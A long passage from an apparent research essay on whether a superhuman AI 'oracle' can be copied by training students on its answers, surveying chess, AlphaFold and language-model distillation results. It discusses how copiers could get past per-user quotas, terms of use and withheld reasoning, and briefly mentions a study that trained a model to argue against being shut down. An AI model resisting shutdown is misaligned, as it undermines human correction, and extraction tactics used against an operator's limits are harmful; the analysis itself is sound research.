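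The choice of questions had a larger effect than the form of the answers. Common opening positions appear in many games, so the researchers removed the duplicates before training. When they restored the positions' natural frequencies, the share of puzzles solved fell from 83% to 50%. A customer who collects whatever answers an oracle happens to give would also have many near-repeats, which they can avoid by choosing the questions.

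Ruoss and colleagues raised the teacher's time for each label from 0.05 to 0.5 seconds, but the student's score on puzzles stayed between 83% and 85% with no upward trend. This may be a small example of the capacity gap, since the student had only 9 million parameters. However, Stockfish already solves 99.8% of the puzzles at the shortest setting, so the extra time may have changed few of the labels that mattered.

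The student's skill also depended partly on the kind of position it had trained on. In Chess960, the pieces move in the usual way but start in a shuffled order. The smallest student's rating against other programs fell from 2054 in ordinary chess to 1539 in this variant. A person who understood the general principles would probably lose fewer rating points, though Ruoss and colleagues didn't test that. They also didn't test the larger students on Chess960.

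### Closing the gap with search and practice

Ruoss and colleagues left open whether more data and larger networks would bring the student level with Stockfish. Some of the shortfall seems to have come from the student's design. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) built a 191-million-parameter network whose structure reflects the geometry of the board, and trained it on games by Leela Chess Zero, an engine that combines a neural network with a search. In a tournament set up like the earlier one, their student reached a rating of 2374 with one evaluation per position and 2466 when it evaluated each legal move. To anchor the scale, the researchers fixed the rating of the earlier 270-million-parameter student at its previous value of 2299. With one evaluation per position, the new student used about one fifty-sixth of the earlier student's computation.

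The two experiments differ in their labels as well as their network design. Leela's labels give the share of its search that went to each move, so they are closer to soft labels than a single best move is. Monroe and colleagues also found that students became equally strong whether the engine they learned from used the same type of network or a different one. They conclude that the teacher's strength matters far more than its underlying model. If this holds for an oracle, keeping its architecture secret wouldn't prevent others from copying its skill.

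An imitator can also add its own search. When Monroe and colleagues put their student inside Leela's search, the engine was more than 100 points stronger than with an earlier network, and Leela versions with networks of this design beat Stockfish in several tournaments. The student had learned to judge positions, and the search, a well-known algorithm, added the calculation it lacked. This is easy in chess because a program can use the rules to work out exactly what each move does. Someone imitating an oracle's drug designs would need a good simulation of the human body to search in the same way.

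A student model may also improve beyond imitation through practice. Miłosz and colleagues argue that imitating a teacher that searches prepares a model poorly for playing without search, partly because the model reaches positions that its teacher would have avoided. They had the Chessformer network play against itself without search and rewarded it for good results. After about two thousand training steps, the share of puzzles it solved in a large set rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its playing strength stayed the same or improved slightly.

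Self-play promoted winning moves that the student network had already ranked second or third, but it recovered none to which the network had given a probability below about 5%. A longer run might recover more. This result limits Beren's earlier argument that a student needs only a good start before reinforcement learning can do the rest, because the student must already give the right answer some probability. Miłosz and colleagues also trained one network only on puzzles. It made the largest gains on tactical tests but lost about 260 rating points in actual play, so judging an imitator by its test scores could be badly misleading.

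### Grandmasters and AlphaZero

People have also learned from a superhuman chess program without any verbal explanation, and from very few examples. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in its play that human players might not have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, including current and former world champions.

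The researchers looked for chess ideas in AlphaZero's internal activations, representing each idea as a direction that separates the line of play AlphaZero chose from the lines it rejected. They kept only ideas that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from example positions, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped any idea they could describe as well using activations from human games as using activations from AlphaZero's own games.

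Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of these ideas, with four puzzles for each. They then studied AlphaZero's move in each puzzle and the continuation it had calculated. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same ideas, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The players never received a name or description for any of the ideas. One puzzle depended on a bishop move that provokes a small pawn advance, which makes a queen sacrifice possible several moves later.

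All four players improved, from 0 to 5 correct out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 ideas tested, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), adds that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their final answers but then chose another.

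With so few players and puzzles, and no control group, the result is only suggestive, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. The players may have learned little more than to look for strange-looking moves, and the last set of puzzles may have been easier. The researchers also gave the learners more help than an oracle's operator would have to. They used AlphaZero's internal activations to select the examples, which an outside customer couldn't do. They also showed continuations, which are closer to a short reasoning trace than to a bare deliverable because they reveal part of the plan behind each move.

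The result still matters because each grandmaster saw about a dozen examples, whereas the chess networks needed millions. The grandmasters already had nearly all the knowledge that the puzzles required. Schut and colleagues found something similar when they trained an early version of AlphaZero, which could already play chess, on a small set of selected positions. After 50 passes over the set, it matched the finished version on new positions about as well as it would have after 10,000 to 250,000 more rounds of self-play. An imitator of an oracle would probably start out as a capable general model, so it may need far fewer labels than the billions used in the Stockfish experiment.

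### Training on AlphaFold's predictions

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) presented a network, now known as AlphaFold 2, that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. In a blind test in 2020, its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's median error was 2.8 ångströms.

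AlphaFold 2 learned partly from predicted structures. Jumper and colleagues first trained a network on experimental structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. They used it to predict the structures of about 350,000 other proteins and kept the highest-confidence predictions. They then trained a new network of the same design from scratch on a mixture of experimental and predicted structures. According to the review *AlphaFold2 in biomedical research*, predictions made up 75% of that mixture. Jumper and colleagues report that this considerably improved accuracy over training on the experimental data alone.

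The protein-structure student surpassed its teacher, which Ruoss and colleagues had thought a chess student was unlikely to do by much. It had seen many more kinds of protein, and the researchers had hidden or altered parts of its inputs, so it had to reach the same answers with less information. The experimental structures also helped keep it from copying the teacher's errors. An oracle's imitator might have no such independent data in a field where the oracle is the only source of answers.

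AlphaFold gives each part of a predicted structure a confidence score, which correlates fairly well with that part's actual accuracy. Users need these scores to decide how far to trust a prediction, but people collecting training data can also use them to discard the answers most likely to be wrong. An oracle that reported its confidence honestly would therefore be safer to consult and better for training imitators.

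Researchers outside Google DeepMind have used AlphaFold's answers in the same way. The team behind OpenFold, an open reproduction of AlphaFold 2, wanted to avoid training a first network. *OpenProteinSet* reports that they used AlphaFold 2 to predict about 270,000 structures and trained OpenFold on these together with the experimental ones. On 90 test cases, OpenFold averaged 73.8 on a 100-point accuracy scale and AlphaFold 2 averaged 74.6, a difference well within the margin of error. The team also copied the design from Google DeepMind's published account and used the same public experimental data.

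Other experiments isolate the effect of the predictions more clearly. *SeedFold* (2025) continued training a partly trained structure predictor with and without predicted structures of single protein chains. Without them, accuracy within proteins dropped at once. Training on predicted structures is now routine. They make up 59% of the training mixture in *Triangles Are All You Need* (2026), which tests changes to the open predictor RF3.

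Large numbers of answers may even make up for a less specialised design. AlphaFold 2 has components built specifically for reasoning about the geometry of proteins. In *SimpleFold*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) replaced these with ordinary transformer blocks. They trained their largest model, with 3 billion parameters, on about 9 million predicted structures and 160,000 experimental ones. It came close to the leading predictors on standard tests. But they also gave it the output of a large language model already trained on protein sequences, so the student hadn't learned everything from the structures.

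### Learning a skill the teacher did not offer

A collection of answers can also teach a different skill from the one that produced them. In *Learning inverse folding from millions of predicted structures*, Hsu, Verkuil and colleagues (2022) used AlphaFold 2 to predict structures for 12 million protein sequences, then swapped the questions and answers. Their model received a structure and had to produce a sequence that would fold into it. AlphaFold 2 doesn't perform this task, which is a central step in designing new proteins.

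The usual measure is the share of a natural protein's amino acids that the model recovers from the protein's shape. Enlarging the training set from fewer than 20,000 structures to 12 million raised this share from 42% to 51% on structures unlike those in training. A larger network helped little unless the dataset also grew.

The swap also makes the teacher's mistakes less harmful. The sequences come from nature, so the target is always a real protein, and AlphaFold's errors affect only the input. An operator therefore needs to consider what a student could learn from the oracle's answers, as well as which skill the oracle is displaying. A large set of designs paired with predictions of how they behave could train either a predictor or a designer, depending on which half the student has to produce.

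More answers brought diminishing returns in a third task. *AlphaFold distillation for inverse protein design* trained a small model to predict AlphaFold's confidence in a structure directly from the sequence. It used only the confidence scores because AlphaFold's underlying probabilities were hard to collect or unavailable. Increasing the training set from 1 million to 10 million examples lowered the loss from 2.63 to 2.43, but increasing it to 60 million lowered the loss only to 2.40. With 1 million examples that weren't balanced between high and low scores, the loss was 3.24. These losses come from different datasets and are only roughly comparable, but they fit the result with duplicate chess positions, where the choice of questions also mattered more than their number.

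### Why these tasks suit an imitator

Chess and protein folding are close to ideal for training on answers because each is a single narrow task with a fixed format. Every chess question is a position on the same 64 squares, and every protein question is a string of the same 20 or so letters. A general oracle's mixed output would contain fewer examples of any one skill, and the patterns would be harder to find without a common format.

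The questions were also readily available, since Lichess stores enormous numbers of games and biologists have recorded billions of protein sequences. The teachers needed little time for each answer, and researchers could measure progress precisely by playing games or comparing predictions with experiments. Any of these advantages may be missing for the questions that people would most want to ask an oracle.

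The gap between teacher and student was also modest. Stockfish's advantage over the chess student comes largely from a search that anyone can program, and AlphaFold 2 learned from public data that its imitators could also use. A superintelligent oracle might have abilities that no such search or public data could reproduce. These experiments show that a student can learn most of a superhuman skill from answers without explanations under good conditions, but we can't use them to estimate how quickly the transfer would weaken as conditions got worse.

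### AlphaFold's free database and limited server

Google DeepMind has released AlphaFold's answers in two different ways, one of which is the AlphaFold Protein Structure Database, a free download. According to Wang and colleagues, who took much of their training data from the database, it and a similar collection from another model together contain hundreds of millions of predicted structures. For proteins in the database, developers of a student model don't have to query AlphaFold.

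AlphaFold Server runs a newer version, AlphaFold 3, which also handles complexes of proteins with other molecules. Users submit their own sequences and receive predictions. According to training material from EMBL-EBI, the European Bioinformatics Institute, a job can contain at most 5,000 tokens, where one amino acid counts as one token, and there is a daily quota of jobs. The server is for non-commercial use only, and users may not train machine learning models on its outputs.

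Such a quota would seriously hinder a single user. At 30 jobs a day, one account would need 32 years to collect the 350,000 structures that AlphaFold 2's developers used, but a thousand accounts would need less than two weeks. A per-user limit therefore works only if the operator can recognise people who are working together.

The legal terms are meant to cover what the quota doesn't. Non-commercial researchers can apply to run Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* themselves, but the request form forbids them to use its output to train similar structure predictors. They may publish and share the output if they include a notice of the terms, so predictions can reach people who never signed the form, and the ban then depends on those people reading the notice and obeying it. Google's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use*, written for a model that makes predictions about DNA, go further. They count a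 model trained on AlphaGenome's outputs to perform similarly as a derivative of AlphaGenome, even if its makers never used the original parameters.

These restrictions also came after other groups had learned to build strong predictors of their own. The predicted structures used to train RF3 in *Triangles Are All You Need* came from RF3 itself, so RF3's developers could generate as many as they wanted without using AlphaFold Server.

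## Experiments on imitating language models

The chess networks learned a single task from scratch, whereas an oracle's imitator would probably be a pre-trained language model. Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about what such a model gains from training on a stronger model's answers. Early experiments suggested that it learns little more than the stronger model's writing style. In later experiments, imitators improved greatly at mathematics and programming, but it remained unclear whether they had acquired a new ability or training had elicited one they already had.

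### Style without knowledge

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned open models, mostly from Meta's LLaMA family, on text written by OpenAI's models. The best-known results were Alpaca and Vicuna. Vicuna's developers used GPT-4 as a judge and put Vicuna's quality at 90% of ChatGPT's. Many people in the industry concluded that companies with closed models would soon have no advantage.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested this conclusion by building their own imitators. They gathered about 50,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of this text. They didn't have to query ChatGPT for any of it, because other people had already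 published the answers. An oracle's answers could accumulate publicly in the same way, even if each customer asked only a few questions.

About 70 crowd workers compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Standard tests gave a very different result. Training on the conversations didn't improve factual knowledge, programming or problem solving, and adding more conversations didn't help. On Natural Questions, a test of short factual questions, it lowered the scores:

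| Training data | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (original LLaMA) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31.

The imitators had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the imitator also used a list 81% of the time, compared with 13% for the original LLaMA and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitator explained a machine learning method with the same layout and confidence, but ChatGPT's explanation was mostly correct and the imitator's was completely wrong. Crowd workers who don't know the subject easily miss such errors. When the researchers used GPT-4 as a judge, its ratings showed the same trends as the crowd workers' ratings, which casts some doubt on Vicuna's 90% figure.

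Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a language model gets its abilities mainly from pre-training, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning only teaches it to draw on them. They advised open-source developers to work on larger base models, because these did improve the test scores. They also warned that training a model on answers it has no basis for may teach it to guess.

Their results on narrow imitation limit this conclusion. Starting from ten pairs of trivia questions and answers, they had ChatGPT write 6,000 similar pairs. Training on these closed about a third of the gap to ChatGPT for the 7-billion-parameter model and nearly two thirds for the larger one. Knowing who sang one song doesn't help anyone name the singer of another, so much of the gain probably came from learning to retrieve facts already stored in the models. An imitator should have more to learn from examples of a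 skill with general methods, such as engineering design.

### DeepSeek-R1's students

Much stronger evidence that imitation can transfer skill came in January 2025 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that learned to write long reasoning traces, mainly through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek generated 800,000 samples with this model and used them to fine-tune open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), about 600,000 of the samples involved reasoning and 200,000 covered writing and other general tasks. The samples came from DeepSeek's own model, so this experiment is separate from the allegations that the company also trained on the outputs of other companies' models.

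For comparison, the developers trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, directly by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. The student of the same size, which had only imitated R1, did better on every test:

| Test | Reinforcement learning | Imitation of R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
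| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

The student came within about seven points of its teacher on AIME, with about a twentieth as many parameters. Gudibande and colleagues had found no benefit from broad imitation in several areas, including problem solving and programming. DeepSeek's students had several advantages over the 2023 imitators, including better base models, more samples and the teacher's full reasoning traces. The results don't show how much the students would have learned from final answers alone.

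The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9 on AIME, against 9.3 for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. But it scored only 33.8 on the science questions, where GPT-4o scored 49.9, and 16.9 on programming, where GPT-4o scored 32.9. It had apparently learned how to work through a mathematics problem without acquiring the broader knowledge that the other tests require, a limitation it still shared with the 2023 imitators.

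Imitation doesn't always beat reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning beat imitation for models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and for a later version of Qwen2.5-32B with better reinforcement learning. But *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that imitation won with a small number of examples when both methods started from the same base model. The outcome seems to depend on the training questions and on how well each group carried out its preferred method.

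A copier can also combine imitation with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's developers trained their student models without reinforcement learning to show what imitation could do alone, and they expected that adding it would improve the students substantially. They also thought that going beyond human intelligence might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. This may limit how far imitation can advance the field, but an oracle's imitator would only have to catch up with the oracle.

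### A thousand examples

Within weeks, two other groups reported similar gains from far fewer examples. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces and answers from Google's Gemini. The training took 26 minutes on 16 processors. The fine-tuned model scored 50.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 26.7% for the original model and 60.0% for Gemini. Its score rose to 56.7% when the researchers made it continue by adding the word "Wait" each time it was about to stop.

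Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, used 817 problems with solutions from people and several models, including R1. Their version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 57.1%. It also improved on exam questions in Chinese, although the training set contained no Chinese problems. The table compares these results with those from larger training sets, all on versions of the same base model:

| Training set | Examples | AIME 2024 | Source |
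|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice from s1's pool | 1,000 | 36.7 | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| s1's selection | 1,000 | 50.0 | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| s1's whole pool | 59,000 | 53.3 | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 | Ye and colleagues |
| NuminaMath | 100,000 | 6.5 | Ye and colleagues |
| OpenThoughts (solutions by R1) | 114,000 | 50.2 | Ye and colleagues |
| DeepSeek's samples from R1 | 800,000 | 72.6 | *DeepSeek-R1* |

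AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points and small differences in score mean little. The groups also tested their models differently. Ye and colleagues measured the original Qwen2.5-32B at 16.5%, ten points below the figure in s1. Still, the largest differences are far too big to be noise, and some of the much larger training sets produced worse students than the two small ones.

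The small training sets took a lot of work to assemble. Ye and colleagues started from tens of millions of problems and discarded those that existing models could solve easily. Muennighoff and colleagues had Gemini answer all 59,000 questions in their pool before they chose 1,000, partly by the length of its reasoning, so they made 59 queries for every training example. An operator who read only the headline result might set a limit of a few hundred queries and expect it to be just below what a copier needs, though this method would need many times more. But a copier could avoid most of these queries by choosing questions that its own model fails on, which it can do without the oracle.

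### New ability or elicitation

Muennighoff and colleagues think that pre-training had already exposed their student to large amounts of reasoning, and that fine-tuning on a thousand examples merely activated the ability to reason. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) likewise describes the result as revealing an ability latent in the pre-trained weights. Ye and colleagues go further and propose that, however hard the task, the number of examples needed depends mainly on how complete the student's existing knowledge is and how well the examples show it what to do.

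The contents of s1's training set support this view. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the answers correct, and Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted to capture the reasoning process. A student can learn to work at length and check its steps from wrong answers, even though it can't learn correct mathematics from them. Increasing the set from 1,000 to 59,000 examples hardly changed the score, which is also consistent with this view.

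Ye and colleagues tested the idea more directly by training an older model, Qwen1.5-32B, on the same 817 examples. It has the same architecture and number of parameters as Qwen2.5-32B, but its pre-training data was weaker, particularly in mathematics and programming. After training, the older model scored 10.0% on AIME and about 60% on MATH-500, while the newer one scored 57.1% and about 95%. The older model presumably started lower as well, so these final scores don't show exactly how much less it gained. But both models were trained on identical examples, so the examples can't explain the 47-point difference on AIME.

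Another test compares the student with its own base model when both can try each problem many times. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 1%, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds. A student that improves from 1% to 60% on such a problem may therefore have only become more reliable at something it could already do. If the student solves problems that the base model misses in hundreds of attempts, elicitation is a less convincing explanation.

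*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) applied this test to DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student, using up to 256 attempts. The student solved clearly more problems than its base model, however many attempts both were given. Training the base model with reinforcement learning did not extend the range of problems it could solve. The researchers concluded that imitation had given the student new patterns of reasoning from the stronger teacher.

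*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) agrees that DeepSeek's student gained something new, but attributes it to knowledge. Its researchers trained their own student only on the teacher's responses to questions that the base model already answered correctly in some attempts. This student became more accurate, but the range of problems it could solve did not grow meaningfully, whereas DeepSeek's student improved in both respects. The comparison isn't clean, because DeepSeek's student was trained on a different set of 800,000 samples, which may have differed in more than the knowledge they contained. Even so, it suggests that to give a student a new ability, a copier has to collect answers to questions the student can't yet answer.

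Attempts are also hard to count, because a reasoning model often tries several solutions within one response. *ReJump* (2025) found that each solution a distilled model tried was less likely to succeed than one from its base model, but the distilled model did better overall because it tried more solutions, with more variety. Comparing one response from each model therefore gives the distilled model more chances. Lucky guesses, on the other hand, may make a base model's score at high k overstate its latent ability. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would get 23% of the problems right at least once in 256 attempts.

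The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) treats both effects as real. Examples can introduce ways of solving a problem that the student would not otherwise reliably find. When the student already has much of the ability, they can help it choose among things it can already do. The results in mathematics fit this. Training on a thousand examples raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on AIME to between 50% and 57%, and training on 800,000 raised it to 73%. Elicitation can explain most of the first gain, but probably not all of the second.

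A cleaner experiment would use a skill that pre-training can't have covered, such as programming in a newly invented language, and track the student's score as the number of examples grows. The score should level off early, as it did in s1, if training only elicits an existing ability, and keep rising for much longer if the student is learning something new. The chess networks came close to this design because they began with no ability to elicit, and they kept improving over millions of labels.

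### When a better teacher makes a worse student

An oracle would be a much stronger teacher than R1, but that might not help its students. An early attempt to describe the capacity gap in numbers, *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023), proposed that the size of the student determines the best size for its teacher. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, tested this on a larger scale, with teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They found that the teacher's size matters only through its loss, the cross-entropy of its predictions on ordinary text. A lower loss means better predictions. Their law for the student's loss L_S is

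L_S = L_T + (1 / L_T^c₀) · (1 + (L_T / (d₁ · M))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁·f₁) · (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

L_T is the teacher's loss, N is the number of parameters in the student, and D is the number of tokens in its distillation data. M is the loss the student would have reached with ordinary training on the same amount of text. The other symbols are positive constants the researchers fitted to their experiments. The law matched the measured losses to within about 1%.

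The student's loss is thus the teacher's loss plus a penalty for imperfect imitation. A larger student or more data reduces the penalty, and with unlimited amounts of both, the student would match its teacher. However, the penalty grows as the teacher improves, because its predictions become harder to reproduce. When the teacher is far stronger than the student, the factor containing M is close to 1. For a given student and dataset, the law then simplifies to

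L_S ≈ L_T + K / L_T^c₀

where K is small for a strong student with plenty of data. The values below use c₀ = 2 and two invented values of K, to show the shape of the curve rather than the real size of the effect:

| Teacher's loss | Weaker student (K = 4) | Stronger student (K = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3.44 | 3.06 |
| 2.0 | 3.00 | 2.13 |
| 1.5 | 3.28 | 1.72 |
| 1.0 | 5.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.8 | 7.05 | 1.58 |

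The weaker student does best with a teacher whose loss is 2.0 and does worse with a better teacher whose loss is 1.5. The stronger student benefits from better teachers until their loss reaches 1.0. In the real experiments, too, the larger the student, the stronger its best teacher was. Busbridge and colleagues describe the gap as a difference in how well the teacher and student can learn, with a difference in size as a special case.

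They also found that ordinary training matches or beats distillation once the student has enough data and computing power. Ordinary training wouldn't help a copier in a field where the oracle is the only source of examples.

We can't use this law to predict how well an oracle's imitator would perform. The students learned from the teacher's full probabilities and began without any pre-training, while an oracle's imitator would learn from text answers after extensive pre-training. More fundamentally, the law describes only how well a model predicts ordinary text. Some of that text is unpredictable for any model, so even a superintelligent oracle's loss couldn't fall below a certain level. The oracle might predict web pages only slightly better than current models do but be vastly better at designing drugs, and the law doesn't cover such differences.

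*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* measured the gap in mathematical skill instead. Its researchers had different teachers solve the same 7,500 problems, trained ten students on the solutions and averaged their scores over five tests. These are the results for four of the Qwen2.5 students:

| Student's parameters | Small teacher (3 billion) | Large teacher (72 billion) | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
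|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.4 | 16.9 | 19.5 | 14.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 33.0 | 32.2 | 34.2 | 27.0 |
| 7 billion | 42.3 | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 |
| 32 billion | 53.0 | 59.5 | 59.3 | 73.0 |

The two smallest students did worse with the strong teacher and with long reasoning, while the others did better. Long reasoning, which came from a model trained to produce it, raised the largest student's score by almost 14 points compared with short reasoning. The gap in these experiments therefore affected only small students and was gone by 7 billion parameters. A student with 3 billion parameters scored higher when trained on a mixture of one part long reasoning to four parts short (45.9) than on long (40.3) or short (43.4) alone, so choosing the training data carefully can close some of the gap.

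The researchers also found that training most changed how the students used words such as "wait" and "but", which are part of the teacher's style. In 2023, a similar change in style did not make student models better at solving problems. But a reasoning model often writes "wait" just before it checks its work, so in this case the style may be part of the skill of solving problems.

### Abilities lost through imitation

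Training on another model's text can also damage abilities the student already has. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning improved models on their training tasks but lowered their scores for general abilities, such as following instructions and understanding several languages, by an average of 33.2 percentage points.

Part of the damage may depend on which model wrote the training text. To isolate this effect, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to show concern for animal welfare. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the first version of every answer, and then either GPT-4.1 or Qwen itself rewrote the answers to bring out the reasons behind them. Qwen kept more of its score on the GPQA science questions when it trained on its own rewrites, but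 it learned the new behaviour more strongly from GPT-4.1's. The same happened when they trained it to argue against being shut down.

Rewrites by a stronger writer, Anthropic's Sonnet 5, also lowered the science score, whereas rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model from the student's own family, preserved it about as well as the student's own rewrites did. De la Fuente and Conmy infer that the effect depends on how close the text is to what the student would have written.

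This seems to conflict with s1 and LIMO, in which training on other models' reasoning raised GPQA scores by about 8 and 19 points. Differences between the students may explain this. The 2025 student, Qwen2.5-32B, was not a reasoning model, so it had no habit of long reasoning for the training to disrupt. The 2026 students already had their own way of reasoning, and their new training was about behaviour rather than solving problems. If that is right, the benefits of imitation may become more mixed as students improve, even though better students also have more knowledge to draw on.

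An oracle's answers would presumably be very unlike anything a student would write, so this problem could be severe. But de la Fuente and Conmy found an easy remedy. In a larger experiment, they trained Qwen3-32B on text by Claude and mixed in ordinary questions that the student had answered itself. This recovered most of the lost score without weakening the new behaviour. Mixing in the same questions with answers by Sonnet did not have this effect. Training the student on its own answers afterwards eroded the new behaviour but also restored the score, so the original training had probably suppressed the student's ability rather than erased it. A copier could also keep an unmodified version of the student for everything except the skill it wants to copy.

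### A teacher far above every student

Training can't elicit an ability that no student has in latent form. If an oracle's skill is entirely new, a thousand examples should do much less than they did in s1 and LIMO. A copier would need transfer like DeepSeek's, which took 800,000 samples, but from a teacher much further ahead of its students than R1 was. In practice, an oracle's advantage would probably be mixed. Some of its results might depend on ideas that no student has, and others on combining known methods more carefully, which a few good examples might be enough to elicit. The oracle's operator couldn't easily tell in advance which results were of which kind.

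The capacity gap, like a limit on the number of answers, protects an operator less as students improve. Training on Ye and colleagues' examples produced a much stronger student from Qwen2.5 than from Qwen1.5, so a test showing that current models can't learn from an oracle's answers could soon be out of date.

Copiers can also narrow the gap by training the largest student model available and using it to teach smaller ones, or by asking the oracle for solutions that a present-day engineer could follow. An operator would find such requests hard to refuse, since customers need designs they can build and maintain.

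For some tasks, a customer wouldn't need to train a model at all. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models write programs to help a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, answer questions about what the characters in a situation believe and want. Each strong model could practise on 195 labelled examples. The best program raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy from 49% to 91% on a test set of 3,900 questions, without changing its parameters. Most of the gain came from ordinary code that took over steps the model did unreliably, along with strict rules for the format of its answers. Of the two models they tried to help, the weaker one gained more.

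Such a program would look like any other deliverable, but an oracle that wrote one would be handing over part of its skill as working code. The method has limits, however. In one of the four sets of questions, the answers followed rules simple enough to program, and few valuable skills would be that simple. The remaining errors were concentrated in the hardest questions, such as those about what one character thinks another believes about a third.

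## Experiments in which the reasoning is withheld

DeepSeek's students learned from R1's complete reasoning traces, which the operator of an oracle would withhold. Other groups have trained students on a strong model's answers without the traces. Students that only imitated the answers usually learned much less, and sometimes they got worse. But a copier can also have another model write the missing reasoning, or have the student work out its own solution and check it against the oracle's answer.

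### Answers, summaries and full traces

In *NaturalThoughts*, Li, Emad and colleagues (2025) had R1 answer questions from many fields. They then trained the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct either on R1's reasoning traces and answers or on the answers alone. The original model scored 29.0% on the GPQA Diamond science questions. It reached 34.0% after training on answers alone and 37.6% after training on both, so the answers alone produced more than half of the gain.

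This may overstate what a student would learn from answers without explanations, because R1's final answers can include a short explanation. The student trained on them wrote an average of 321 tokens per question, although a multiple-choice question needs only one letter.

The student trained on traces wrote about 8,700 tokens per question. When Li and colleagues told the answers-only student to think carefully first, it wrote 541 tokens, and its score fell to 32.4%. This student had apparently learned some of what R1 would answer without learning to work on a problem for longer. That is a serious handicap because a language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so a student that goes straight to its answer can do little computation to find it.

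A copier may not need many traces to avoid this handicap. Li and colleagues trained another student on traces for the 36% of questions on which R1 and a weaker model disagreed, and on bare answers for the rest. It scored 38.9%, slightly more than the student that had traces for every question. An operator who hides the reasoning except on difficult problems, where customers most want an explanation, could therefore still give copiers most of its value as training data.

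In 2026, another group of researchers got a worse result from answers alone. They put 10,000 questions to R1 and trained two students, from the Qwen and Llama families, on different parts of its output. JEEBench consists of problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam:

| Training data | MATH-500, Qwen | MATH-500, Llama | JEEBench, Qwen | JEEBench, Llama | LiveCodeBench, Qwen | LiveCodeBench, Llama |
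|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 42.1 | 28.3 | 16.6 | 28.9 | 13.1 |
| Answers | 61.0 | 44.0 | 21.6 | 17.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 |
| Answers and short summaries | 63.0 | 45.8 | 24.0 | 18.2 | 25.6 | 11.7 |
| Full traces | 79.8 | 64.4 | 44.8 | 28.1 | 33.2 | 10.4 |

Training on answers lowered all of Qwen's scores and barely helped Llama. Adding summaries never raised a score by more than 2.4 points, while full traces raised both students' MATH-500 scores by about 20 points compared with answers alone. The researchers suggest that developers had already tuned both students carefully for such tests, and that short answers disrupted the students' reasoning.

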